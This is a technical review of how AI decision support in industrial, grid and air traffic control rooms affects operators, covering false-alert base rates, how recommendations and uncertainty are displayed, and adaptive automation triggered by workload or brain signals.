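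A fluent summary can still be wrong. At Milford Haven, a language model given the control system's data might have written that the outlet valve was open and the vessel was filling because of high inflow. This explanation would have matched the valve reading, and its clarity might have discouraged the operators from questioning that reading. A safer summary would link each statement to the alarms and readings behind it, label causes as possible, and list any unexplained alarms.

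The AI can also add to the messages an operator has to handle. If an operator gets nine alarms an hour and a new tool adds six notices that require a response, the total of 15 exceeds the target of 12. The team should count these notices in the alarm rate and remove any messages the notices replace.

The adviser in the formaldehyde plant shows the limits of adding advice to an existing list. People with the AI had fewer alarms in both tank scenarios than those with only on-screen procedures, probably because they acted before more alarms started. In the flood, the number of alarms did not differ significantly, and the AI group acknowledged more of them (p = 0.018). The adviser did not filter alarms, so this result does not show how well filtering would work.

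Before trying a filter with operators, the team can run recorded alarm floods through it and check whether every alarm that needed action stayed visible. Some of these floods should combine two faults. In simulator trials, the team should then compare the AI with the repaired alarm list, because the original 40 alarms would be too easy to improve on.

### Why most alerts for rare faults are false

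Suppose a detector checks a pump 10,000 times, and a fault is present in ten of those checks. If the detector recognises 99% of faults and raises a false alert in 1% of the healthy checks, it will produce about ten correct alerts and 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 11 is real.

The detector is not performing badly. There are simply so many healthy checks that 1% of them greatly outnumber the faults. The share of alerts that are real is

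s × p/(s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of checks with a fault, s is the share of faults detected and f is the share of healthy checks that cause an alert. With s at 99% and f at 1%, the result depends heavily on how rare the fault is:

| Checks with a fault | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, software that never raises an alert is still 99.9% accurate. A team buying a detector should ask the supplier how many alerts a day it will produce in their plant and how many of them will be real.

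False alerts also change how people respond. In experiments published by James Bliss and colleagues in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If operators did this with the detector above and could not tell real alerts from false ones, they would ignore 10 of every 11 real faults. Frequent false alerts may explain why the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen hardly sped up the dispatchers.

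Making the detector stricter can reduce false alerts. If it found 90% of faults but gave false alerts in only 0.1% of healthy checks, it would find nine of the ten faults and produce ten false alerts instead of 100, so nearly half the alerts would be real. Whether this is worth missing one more fault depends on how much harm that fault could do and whether another alarm would catch it. The team could also send uncertain detections to a silent list and sound an alarm only when an independent reading supports them.

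### Quieting alarms the operator expects

An accurate alarm can still be a nuisance if the operator has already anticipated the problem. Herdt and colleagues tested whether eye tracking could identify such cases. Their software still showed expected alarms, but without sound and with a yellow outline instead of a yellow highlight.

The 24 participants, all engineering students, watched plant readings on one screen and tried to predict which would cause an alarm. On another screen, they had to keep the level in a water tank between 20% and 60%. The software quieted an alarm if the participant had looked at the reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm. Depending on the version of the software, the reading also had to be close to its limit, fluctuating strongly, or on course to cross the limit.

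Participants preferred the quieter alarms, but did not control the tank significantly better with them (p = 0.263). Herdt and colleagues suggest that the tank task took so much attention that it hid any benefit. Only the alarm task had sounds, so muting them also removed less competition than it might in a real control room.

The odds of a correct prediction were almost four times higher when the software had quieted the alarm, so where people looked gave some indication of what they expected. However, participants often failed to predict even the quieted alarms. The software quieted alarms most often for fluctuating readings, but participants did not predict those alarms best, perhaps because they kept looking at the readings out of uncertainty. In a control room, the software might therefore quiet an alarm for an operator who is confused by the reading.

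Each trial lasted about a minute and had only one alarm, so the experiment does not show how the method would work in an alarm flood. If a team wants to try the method, low-priority alarms are the place to start. High-priority alarms should keep their sound even if the operator has looked at the reading.

### Predicting whether the response will be correct

AI can also monitor operators for signs that they are not coping with the alarms. Amazu and Mietkiewicz used simulator records from 87 participants for this. The records include how many alarms occurred, how many the participant acknowledged, how many plant diagrams they opened and how quickly they responded.

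Their Bayesian network predicted success or failure correctly in 89.5% of test runs. Always predicting success would have been correct in 72% of those runs. The network identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were right. The number of alarms and the scenario were the most useful predictors. How quickly someone took the first action did not help predict whether they would get the response right.

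The study does not show that such a model could warn anyone in time. The alarm count covered the whole run, and a failing plant produces more alarms, so the failure itself may have raised the count. The model's inputs also included the scenario. Each person did three scenarios, and the paper does not mention keeping one person's runs together when dividing the data, so the training and test data may have included runs from the same people.

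Rare failures would cause the same difficulty as rare faults. Operators failed in 28% of the simulator runs. If they failed in only one upset in 100 and the model performed equally well, only about 12% of its warnings would be right. A useful next test would give the model only the first two or three minutes of each run, with operators and faults it had not seen. Until then, the records are better used after simulator sessions, for finding out which alarms and displays crews struggle with.

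## Presenting AI recommendations so that operators can judge them

An AI recommendation proposes an action, unlike an alarm, which only calls for attention, so the operator has to decide whether the recommendation is right. Operators over-rely on the AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. A display can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other, so the design team has to count them separately.

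A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a display helps operators judge AI recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 90 good decisions but catches no errors. Another operator rejects the ten wrong recommendations and ten of the right ones, and also makes 90 good decisions.

### One recommendation or several options

A single recommendation is the quickest to read, but an operator who rejects it has to find an alternative alone, often with less time left. Comparing several options takes longer, but it lets the operator see the advantages and disadvantages of each.

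A single recommendation also hides a judgment about what matters. In this invented example, a grid operator can relieve an overloaded line by splitting junctions in substations:

| Plan | Highest line loading | Junctions split |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 118% | 0 |
| Split one junction | 97% | 1 |
| Split two junctions | 88% | 2 |

To pick one plan, the software has to weigh loading against complexity. If it counts each split junction as 10 percentage points of loading, the totals are 118, 107 and 108, and it recommends one split. If it counts each split as 5 points, the totals are 118, 102 and 98, and it recommends two. An operator who sees only the recommended plan cannot tell how close the totals were. With the table, the operator can choose the simpler plan on a quiet day and the plan with the larger margin when a storm is coming.

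TenneT's GridOptions tool, introduced earlier, is built on this idea. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, list five things that the first version tries to minimise:

- the load on lines when all equipment is working
- the load after any single failure
- the number of times in the day when operators have to switch something
- the number of split junctions
- the amount of switching at each change

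The software draws many random sets of weights for these five objectives. For each set, it finds the sequence of grid layouts with the lowest total cost over the day. That produces too many plans to read, so the software groups them by the substations they use and keeps the best few from each group. This leaves about 20 to 30 plans that differ in approach as well as score.

Operators see the plans in a table with a column for each hour of the day. Each column shows the highest loading, the number of substations to change and the number of split junctions, with yellow and red marking values above warning limits. The table also includes the default plan, which splits no junctions, for comparison. From the table, operators can open the detailed loadings or a drawing of the switches. The developers found that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

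Even so, the developers feared that a new set of plans every day would overwhelm operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The search also took a long time to run. The first version in the control room therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the software checked against each day's forecast. The developers planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. A fixed list leaves out some of the best solutions, but it is a sensible compromise because operators already understand the plans on it, and a misunderstood plan could cause an overload.

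Another way to shorten the list is to remove plans that no operator would use. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed layouts to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The researchers then turned the answers into rules for the software.

### What the GridOptions evaluation tested

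The developers call the tool a form of evaluative AI, meaning software that gives evidence for and against several options rather than one answer to accept or reject. They expect this approach to draw on operators' expertise, which is plausible, since an operator may know something that was not in the forecast. They also expect it to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but testing that would require giving operators bad advice, which the 2025 evaluation did not do.

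Viebahn and colleagues ran that evaluation in the control room in two rounds. In the first, each of the eight senior operators worked through 11 small tasks with the tool and answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance. Four did every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task.

In the second round, three of the eight operators carried out a few broader tasks in their own way while the researchers recorded them. The operators then filled in NASA-TLX and a usability questionnaire. The researchers had picked two for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the scores, and the third for weaker results.

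| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |

The workload score is the least informative because it comes from only three people, two of them chosen for their skill, who found a few tasks effortless in a dedicated session. This suggests that the screens are clear, but not that the tool would add no load during a busy shift. The trust score is more believable because it covers every user. A moderate trust score is no cause for concern, since operators with little experience of AI have good reason to reserve judgment.

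The recordings showed that operators used the tool in the order its designers intended. They looked at the default plan, found the congested hours, opened the detailed loadings, and then did the same for the alternatives. Sometimes they skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew which ones the plan would use.

None of this shows how operators cope with bad advice, because the tool never gave any, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who opens the table of loadings may be checking the plan or just following the usual steps, and these look the same when there is no error to find. Skipping the drawing saves time when the plan is familiar, but the operator could also miss a wrong switch. To test whether operators catch errors, the team would have to plant some, such as a plan based on an old forecast or one that uses a switch under repair.

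Showing operators several options also protects against error less than the number of options suggests. If 30 plans rely on a forecast that leaves out a solar park, all 30 are wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the error. The screen should also show at least one item from a source other than the forecast, such as the latest measured flow on the line.

### Before or after the operator forms a view

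The team also has to decide when to show the advice. If it appears first, the operator starts from the AI's answer and may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If the operator has to name a cause first, the advice serves as a second opinion, and a disagreement prompts the operator to check both answers. This takes longer, because the operator does the whole diagnosis before reading the advice.

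The closest evidence compares advice with no advice, rather than early advice with late advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had 142 students choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission. The students weighed travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and allowed for conditions such as traffic. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Some students also saw graphs of the software's calculations, which sometimes contained errors.

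With recommendations, students chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 85% without, and made their correct decisions about a second faster. The software's recommendations were right only 82.5% of the time, so students using them also did better than the software alone. But students who saw the graphs were slightly worse at noticing errors in them when they also had a recommendation (93% against 94%). They seem to have examined the information a little less closely once they had an answer.

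The loss was small, and on these figures withholding advice would do more harm than good. However, the students learned after every mission whether they had been right, which would have kept them alert to the software's mistakes. Operators rarely get such quick feedback. The faults they handle are also rare, so they have more to lose from getting out of practice.

In most cases, the time available can determine whether operators make their own assessment before seeing the AI's advice. If a plan takes effect tomorrow, the operator can mark the expected trouble spots before opening the AI's list. If only seven minutes remain, the advice should appear at once, beside the readings that support it. Amazu and colleagues propose a middle option, still untested, which hides suggestions until the operator asks for them.

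### Matching the advice to each controller's style

Operators may reject good advice simply because they would have solved the problem another way. MAHALO, a European research project, tested whether air traffic controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style. Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, 32 of whom provided usable data, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*.

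Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand (six situations, six times each). The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed that controller's own habits in these conflicts, such as which aircraft to turn, in which direction and how far apart to keep the two. Group advice followed the habits of the participants as a whole. Optimal advice came from a learning program designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of anyone's habits.

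The researchers had planned to train a separate model for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few, so they built the personal advice by looking for consistent patterns in each person's solutions. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way and by how much.

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and suggested a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The controllers could accept the heading, nudge it by a few degrees or change it more substantially. Those in Sweden could also reject it. The researchers varied how much the display explained:

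- **Low:** a line showing the suggested heading.
- **Medium:** the line and a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict.
- **High:** both of these and a text that gave the intended distance between the aircraft.

Each controller met two conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of advice and explanation. The results differed between the countries:

| Simulation | Advice mostly accepted unchanged | Advice often altered |
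|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimal | Personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal | Optimal and group |
| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group | Optimal |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers even rated the optimal advice as closer to their own approach than the advice modelled on them, so the personal models had evidently missed something. The optimal advice came early in Italy, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles between aircraft, and late in Sweden, with a target of about 10.5.

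Controllers mostly responded better to optimal advice when the distance it aimed for was close to the one they normally kept. The paper concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the Italian results do not support this as a general rule. There is better evidence that distance is the preference that matters, though the researchers noticed this pattern in the data and then examined it by dividing groups that were already small.

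More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and sometimes lowered agreement. In the second Italian conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the display gave more explanation, but agreement with personal and optimal advice fell. Westin and colleagues think that stating the intended distance helped controllers see that they disagreed with it. They argue that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject it. This is the right goal, so a fall in acceptance can mean that the explanation worked.

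### Familiar advice can be wrong

People may accept personalised advice because it resembles their own work, whether or not it is right. MAHALO recorded acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time, but not whether controllers caught bad suggestions, so its results don't show whether this happens.

Personalisation could also remove the benefit of a second opinion. If an operator misjudges one case in 20, and an AI makes unrelated errors at the same rate, both will be wrong in about one case in 400. If the AI has learned to copy the operator, both could be wrong in one case in 20, and the operator would take the agreement as confirmation.

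*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, warns that systems designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive, a risk that air traffic researchers have hardly studied. The benefit of matching suggestions to a controller's own style is also uncertain. In one earlier experiment described in the survey, controllers accepted 77.8% of suggestions in their own style and 66.7% of those in a colleague's style, but the difference was not statistically significant.

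There is still a good argument for making recommendations somewhat familiar. Controllers can check a familiar manoeuvre quickly because they would have considered the same steps anyway. Unfamiliar advice takes longer to understand, so a controller under time pressure may discard it without reading it. The survey describes a compromise in which software scores each solution for efficiency and similarity to the controller's habits, then picks the best combination. Controllers liked these suggestions almost as much as those based only on their own habits.

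Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust certain settings, above all the distance between aircraft, within a system that otherwise seeks the best solution. This seems the safest form of personalisation, because how much margin to keep above the legal minimum is partly a matter of preference. A team can let operators set such margins within safe limits and keep the AI's diagnosis of facts, such as whether a pump has stopped, independent of what operators usually think.

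### How much reasoning to show

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much a display shows about what the AI is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. In the six relevant here, people responded to an AI's proposals.

Three of those six found that people given more of the reasoning were better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. None found a higher workload. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another. Only one of the six measured situational awareness, and it found an improvement on SAGAT but not on SART. There is therefore very little evidence that explanations improve awareness when people judge proposals.

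Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, and more than half concerned military work. In one exception, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and reported a lower load when their displays showed automatic actions beside the equipment concerned. In a later experiment that put information about plant-wide automation on separate screens, operators noticed fewer deviations in the process. The kind of automation had also changed, but van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. These findings support placing explanations next to the equipment they describe.

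After their review, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues ran an experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, in which 34 ships' navigators interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situational awareness and performance but not their mental workload.

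In newer experiments with students, fuller explanations did not help people reject wrong advice, which suggests a more serious limit. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used the vehicle-choosing task. Fuller explanations made people faster, lowered their workload and helped them accept correct advice, but also made them more inclined to agree with advice in general.

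This is surprising because the screen showed the evidence of the errors. If the software had overlooked heavy rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but still visible on the map. To catch the error, a student had to compare the two and notice the missing symbol. Perhaps students took a tidy graph as proof that the software's analysis was complete. A display could help by listing what the software left out, so that the operator does not have to search for gaps.

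Tatasciore and colleagues also tested explanations on request, hoping that people would read an explanation more carefully if they had chosen to see it. Students asked for the fuller explanation on about 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate. Raising the stakes in the first experiment did not make students ask more often, and in the second experiment about a quarter never asked. A team should therefore not make the only evidence of an error available just on request.

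### Whether explanations cost too much time

At 200 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 18 seconds to read. An operator can spare that once, but reading ten such messages in an alarm flood takes three minutes. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students also took longer when they had the extra graphs, averaging 17.8 seconds for correct decisions compared with 14.2 seconds without them.

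Students took 19.9 seconds when the graph showed only the final score for each vehicle, but 15.7 seconds when it also showed how the software had reached the score, with a symbol and a number for each condition. They were probably faster with the fuller graph because they could follow the calculation instead of reconstructing it. The number of words or symbols therefore does not reliably predict how long an explanation takes.

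An explanation saves time when it replaces a longer check. If an operator needs two minutes to confirm a diagnosis, and the display points to the one reading that would disprove it, the check might take 15 seconds. A general account of how the model works saves no time in an emergency and is better taught in training. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, however, earlier research found that transparency did not offset the harm done by severe time pressure. If a check takes two minutes and the operator has only one, the team has to divide the work differently.

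### Showing uncertainty

Showing operators a confidence percentage beside the advice is of doubtful benefit, even when the percentage is calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% is right about nine times in ten. Without calibration, the percentage cannot help them decide how far to trust the advice.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students did the vehicle-choosing task. About half also saw the software labelled "highly confident", meaning it was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident", meaning it was right 60% of the time. The labels were accurate and students used them, but their decisions were no better overall than those of students who saw no labels.

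When the label read "somewhat confident", students rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. The label made them more cautious but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. They also took longer and rated their workload higher.

Wariness alone did not help, because even low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time. High-confidence advice was right 90% of the time and the two labels appeared equally often, so someone who always followed the advice would be right 75% of the time. Someone who chose the other vehicle whenever confidence was low would be right 90% of the time on half the missions and 40% on the rest, an average of 65%. In an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, and some pilots always did the opposite, which mostly worked. An operator cannot use a label like "low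 confidence" well without knowing whether such advice is more often right or wrong.

The students had only one task, though. Earlier experiments in which people had a second task found that graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" before "too high", did help. Operators are usually doing several things at once, so a confidence label may help them more, by showing which advice to check first.

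Naming the uncertain part of a recommendation is often more useful than giving an overall confidence score. For example, "Forecast wind between 300 and 700 megawatts; this plan works up to 550" gives a grid operator something to watch and a point at which to change plans, unlike "78% confident". In some earlier vehicle experiments, people accepted more correct advice when the display named an uncertain condition, such as the effect of fog on speed, along with the reasoning. The added text takes time to read, so it should appear only when the uncertainty could change the operator's choice.

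### Showing that the AI is outside its limits

Confidence is least reliable when the AI meets a situation it was not built for. Many diagnostic models give each fault they know a score and turn the scores into percentages by comparing them with one another. A common formula is

probability of a fault = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all known faults

If a model scores three known faults at 4, 1 and 0, the first gets about 94%. A fault that the model has never seen might produce scores of −6, −9 and −10. None of the known faults fits well, but the first still gets 94% because the differences between the scores are the same. The percentage only compares the known faults with each other and doesn't account for the possibility that the fault is none of them.

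The warning therefore has to come from separate checks. The simplest test whether the sensors are working, whether the plant is in a state the model covers, such as normal running rather than start-up, and whether each reading is within the range of the training data. Another check detects unusual combinations of readings, since every reading can be normal by itself while the combination is new.

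When the plant is running in conditions the model was not trained for, the display should explain this in terms the operator can act on. "Model not trained for operation with one pump" is better than a grey icon. If the mismatch affects a recommendation, the software should withdraw it, show a message saying so, and keep the readings visible. This spares the operator from judging advice that has no basis, but they must then do the whole task without it at a difficult moment. Operators will start to ignore these warnings if there are too many, as they do with false alarms, so the team should count how many occur in a month of normal operation.

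Operators can easily forget a tool's permanent limits. The first version of GridOptions covered nine substations and searched only for changes to how lines connect inside them. If it listed no good plans, a remedy outside that search could still exist, such as changing the output of a power station. A line on the screen listing the types of remedy searched would prevent that misunderstanding and be easy to add.

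### What researchers have tested in control rooms

Much of the evidence above comes from students choosing vehicles, and studies in control rooms add little to it. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) reviews research that could guide the design of railway control rooms. Only two of the 25 studies it analyses in depth concern railways.

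Twenty of the 25 studies dealt with situational awareness, 12 with trust and seven with explanation. Researchers often mentioned trust but seldom measured it rigorously. Eighteen studies included some form of assessment, but only 11 of these took a user-centred approach to it. Of those 11, only three also took a user-centred approach to design.

Only three studies covered awareness, trust and explanation together. Two came from the formaldehyde plant project, whose participants were mostly students. The third, a railway study by Sobrie and Verschelde, combined personal explanations with a view that let users compare themselves with colleagues, and used interviews to find out whether the explanations were relevant. Railway designers therefore have to take most of their evidence from other fields. They can reasonably reuse methods such as testing with planted errors, but it would be risky to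 assume that effects will be the same size for dispatchers who have to reschedule dozens of connected trains.

### One recommendation, two displays

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display designed around the mistakes an operator could make at each step, such as trusting a faulty sensor, confusing two causes or misjudging the time left. Cho and Lee worked out what information would prevent each mistake. The display shows the most likely diagnosis first, and a click brings up the alternatives with their confidence levels. Other panels show the time left before the plant shuts down automatically, the systems that contributed to the diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators.

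The same approach works for a simpler case. In this invented example, the coolant flow in a chemical plant has dropped, and the AI recommends starting the spare pump:

| Part of the display | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "Start spare pump" | "Start spare pump within 7 minutes" |
| Cause | "Pump failure: 94%" | "Probably: pump stopped. Also possible: valve closed after the pumps" |
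| Reasoning | A chart of 15 variables in another window | "Flow fell to 10% at 14:02", beside the pump on the plant diagram |
| Independent check | None | "If the pump has stopped, motor current is zero", with the live reading |
| Limits | None | "Sensors working. Model covers normal running only" |
| Choices | "Accept" or "Reject" | "Start spare pump" or "Show steps for closed valve" |

Now suppose the AI is wrong. The pump is running, but a valve that both pumps feed has closed. The flow is low in either case, and the model does not use the motor current.

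With the poor display, the operator sees 94% and a low flow that fits the diagnosis, and presses "Accept". The spare pump starts and pushes against the same closed valve. The operator waits in vain for the flow to recover, then has to restart the diagnosis with perhaps three minutes left.

With the better display, the operator checks the AI's claim that the pump has stopped against the motor current. The motor is drawing 40 amps, so the pump has not stopped. The screen already shows the other possible cause, a closed valve, and the operator opens the steps for it with most of the seven minutes left. If the AI had been right, the same check would have taken a few seconds.

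The better display works only if someone has chosen the right instrument reading in advance, and it will not help with a cause that nobody listed. It also gives operators more to read. The team should test both versions on a simulator, stopping the pump in some runs and closing the valve in others. If operators start the spare pump just as often when the motor current contradicts the advice, the extra line is not helping them judge it.

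## Adjusting the AI's help to the operator's state

Adaptive automation changes the amount or kind of help an operator gets as the situation or the operator's state changes. An operator who has two minutes to compare plans at 10:00 may have less than ten seconds at 10:15, when a pump has failed and the telephone is ringing.

Software that adjusts its help to the operator's state works in a loop. In a chemical plant, it might count the open alarms, estimate that the operator has more to do than time allows, take over the routine log entries, and then check whether the operator is catching up. The last step is easy to leave out, but without it nobody will know whether the help is working. If the software sends a message about every log entry it makes, for example, the operator may be no better off.

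Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, call a system adaptive if the software starts the change, adaptable if the person does, and hybrid if either can.

### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A second power line fails | Operators can learn when to expect the change | Assumes that the event overloads everyone |
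| Performance | Three alarms stay unacknowledged for two minutes | Responds to actual difficulty | Comes late, and careful work can look slow |
| Bodily signals | Brain signals suggest a high load | Continuous, and needs no extra task | Intrusive, and the signals have other causes |
| Operator's request | The operator presses "take the log" | The operator knows the plan and stays in charge | A very busy operator may not think of asking |

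In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) favour bodily signals because these give a continuous reading without interrupting the work, although the reading can be wrong.

Software can also estimate load from the surroundings. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crews who review cybersecurity alerts. Under their rules, load is high when there are more than 15 nearby vessels or other contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour. As the load rises, the software handles more low-value alerts itself. It estimates the danger of a cyberattack separately, so that a busy crew still sees serious alerts.

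These rules don't require the crew to wear sensors, but nobody has yet tested whether they predict how well people review alerts. Conklin and colleagues also warn that crews could get used to approving whatever the software does. The researchers therefore propose keeping every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly sending some routine cases back to a person.

For most control rooms, events and requests are the best triggers to start with, because operators can understand both without having to trust a model's estimate of their mental state. Requests alone are probably not enough, because about a quarter of the students in one of the vehicle-choosing experiments never asked for the fuller explanation.

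### Switching on help from brain signals

Aricò and colleagues built an early working version of the loop. Twelve students finishing a three-year air traffic control course in Toulouse directed simulated traffic while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers first recorded each student for three minutes in easy traffic and three in hard traffic, and used the difference to set a personal threshold. During the test, the software averaged its workload estimate over 30 seconds. When the average rose above the threshold, the radar display changed in four ways:

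- It showed only critical alerts.
- It highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio.
- It marked possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour.
- It hid aircraft that were not going to enter the sector.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with these changes available and one without. Each scenario began with five minutes of easy traffic and ended with five minutes of hard traffic.

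The help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic (p = 0.04). In hard traffic, the workload estimate was lower when the help was available (p = 0.04). The students' NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although the paper's discussion treats them as confirming the reduction.

Students also worked faster with the help available (p = 0.045). The researchers timed actions such as opening a menu or passing an aircraft to the next sector, and adjusted for the number of aircraft. They did not report whether the students kept aircraft apart more safely.

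The experiment showed that the loop could run in a realistic simulator, but it is weak evidence for using brain signals as the trigger. The researchers used the same estimate to switch on the help and to measure its benefit. Hiding aircraft also gave the students less to look at, which could have changed their brain signals directly. Most importantly, the researchers did not compare this version with one that left the help on all the time or switched it on when traffic passed a set level. Either might have worked just as well, without electrodes. Even on the calibration recordings, the software distinguished easy from hard traffic with an average accuracy of only 75%.

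Later work addressed the opposite problem, too little involvement. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to controllers who work with highly automated systems.

### CODA, a European successor

CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, added prediction. Its software estimates the controller's current and upcoming traffic, tasks and mental state so it can offer help before a peak. At the lower level of autonomy, the software proposes flights for an AI to manage and the controller approves them. At the higher level, it assigns the flights itself and the controller can take them back.

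*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports a simulation in Madrid in March 2025 in which four controllers handled rising traffic, falling traffic and sudden bursts. Vigilance and situational awareness improved, while stress, fatigue and the number of conflicts between aircraft at peak times fell. Mental workload did not change significantly, which the team attributes partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the extra work of monitoring the aircraft the AI was managing.

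Four people are too few to establish any of these benefits, but the workload result deserves attention because reducing overload was a main reason for building the system. CODA's predictions of workload and fatigue matched the team's expectations reasonably well. Its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

There is less evidence from other industries. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) reviewed 39 papers on manufacturing. They found no publicly documented and validated system that both used live measurements of workers to adjust their work and let the workers influence those adjustments.

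### Predicting that someone will fail

In the formaldehyde plant simulator, Abbas and colleagues tried to predict failure from plant readings, alarms and records of participants' on-screen actions. They used a hidden Markov model, which uses a series of observations to estimate a hidden state, meaning a condition that can't be observed directly. The model needs the probability of each hidden state following another and the probability of each observation in each state.

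Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator is either coping or failing. Each minute, a coping operator has a 10% chance of starting to fail, and a failing operator has a 90% chance of continuing to fail. A burst of alarms occurs in 20% of the minutes when the operator is coping and 80% of the minutes when the operator is failing.

If the model starts with a 10% probability of failing, the chance for the next minute, before it sees any alarms, is

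0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If a burst of alarms then occurs, the probability of failing rises to

(0.18 × 0.8)/(0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47

A second burst in the next minute raises it to about 78%, so the model responds more strongly to several bad signs in a row than to a single one.

Abbas and colleagues' model had three hidden states, one of which they took to indicate that a participant would fail. They judged whether a run had failed by overall performance and by outcomes such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. For the reactor scenario, which had a flood of alarms, they report 95.8% accuracy and show examples in which the model predicted failure well in advance.

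The paper describes no test of the model on people whose data was not used to build it, so the accuracy could be much lower for new people. It also does not give the number of correct and incorrect predictions. With so few participants, one or two more errors would noticeably change the percentage.

It is also unclear how far the model was predicting human failure, because its inputs included plant readings and one of the failure outcomes was an overheating reactor. The model may partly have been detecting a plant already in trouble. Abbas and colleagues had not yet examined how the predicted failures related to participants' workload or situational awareness.

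Even if proper testing confirmed the model's 95.8% accuracy, that would not justify taking control from an operator, because most warnings of a rare failure would be false. If operators failed in ten of 1,000 upsets and the model correctly predicted 95.8% of both failures and successes, about four in five takeovers would interrupt an operator who was going to succeed.

Nobody knows how often the AI would succeed when it took over from an operator. An operator may be failing because a sensor is wrong or the fault is new, and the AI could fail for the same reason. A takeover can also interrupt a remedy that was about to work.

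Abbas and colleagues would let the software act only after the operator confirms. This keeps the decision with a person but gives an overloaded operator one more thing to decide. A prediction of failure is better used to trigger help that does little harm if the prediction is wrong, such as asking a colleague to come over or showing how much time is left.

### When help changes at the wrong moment

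Suppose the software takes over several tasks when the operator's load exceeds a threshold. The load may then fall below the threshold, so the software hands the tasks back and the load rises again. The usual remedy, as with a repeating alarm, is to set a lower threshold for stopping help than for starting it.

CODA's design shows how this works. It rates traffic, tasks and mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, and calculates a score for each:

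score = a × current level + (1 − a) × predicted level

where a is the weight given to the present. The highest of the three scores determines the level of help. With a at 0.5, medium traffic that is about to become high scores 2.5.

Suppose the help starts at 2.5 and the score then alternates between 2 and 2.5. With a single threshold, the help would stop and start each time. If it stops only at 1.5, it stays on until the traffic has clearly eased. CODA also requires the score to stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the help changes. This keeps the help stable but delays changes, which matters in a sudden upset.

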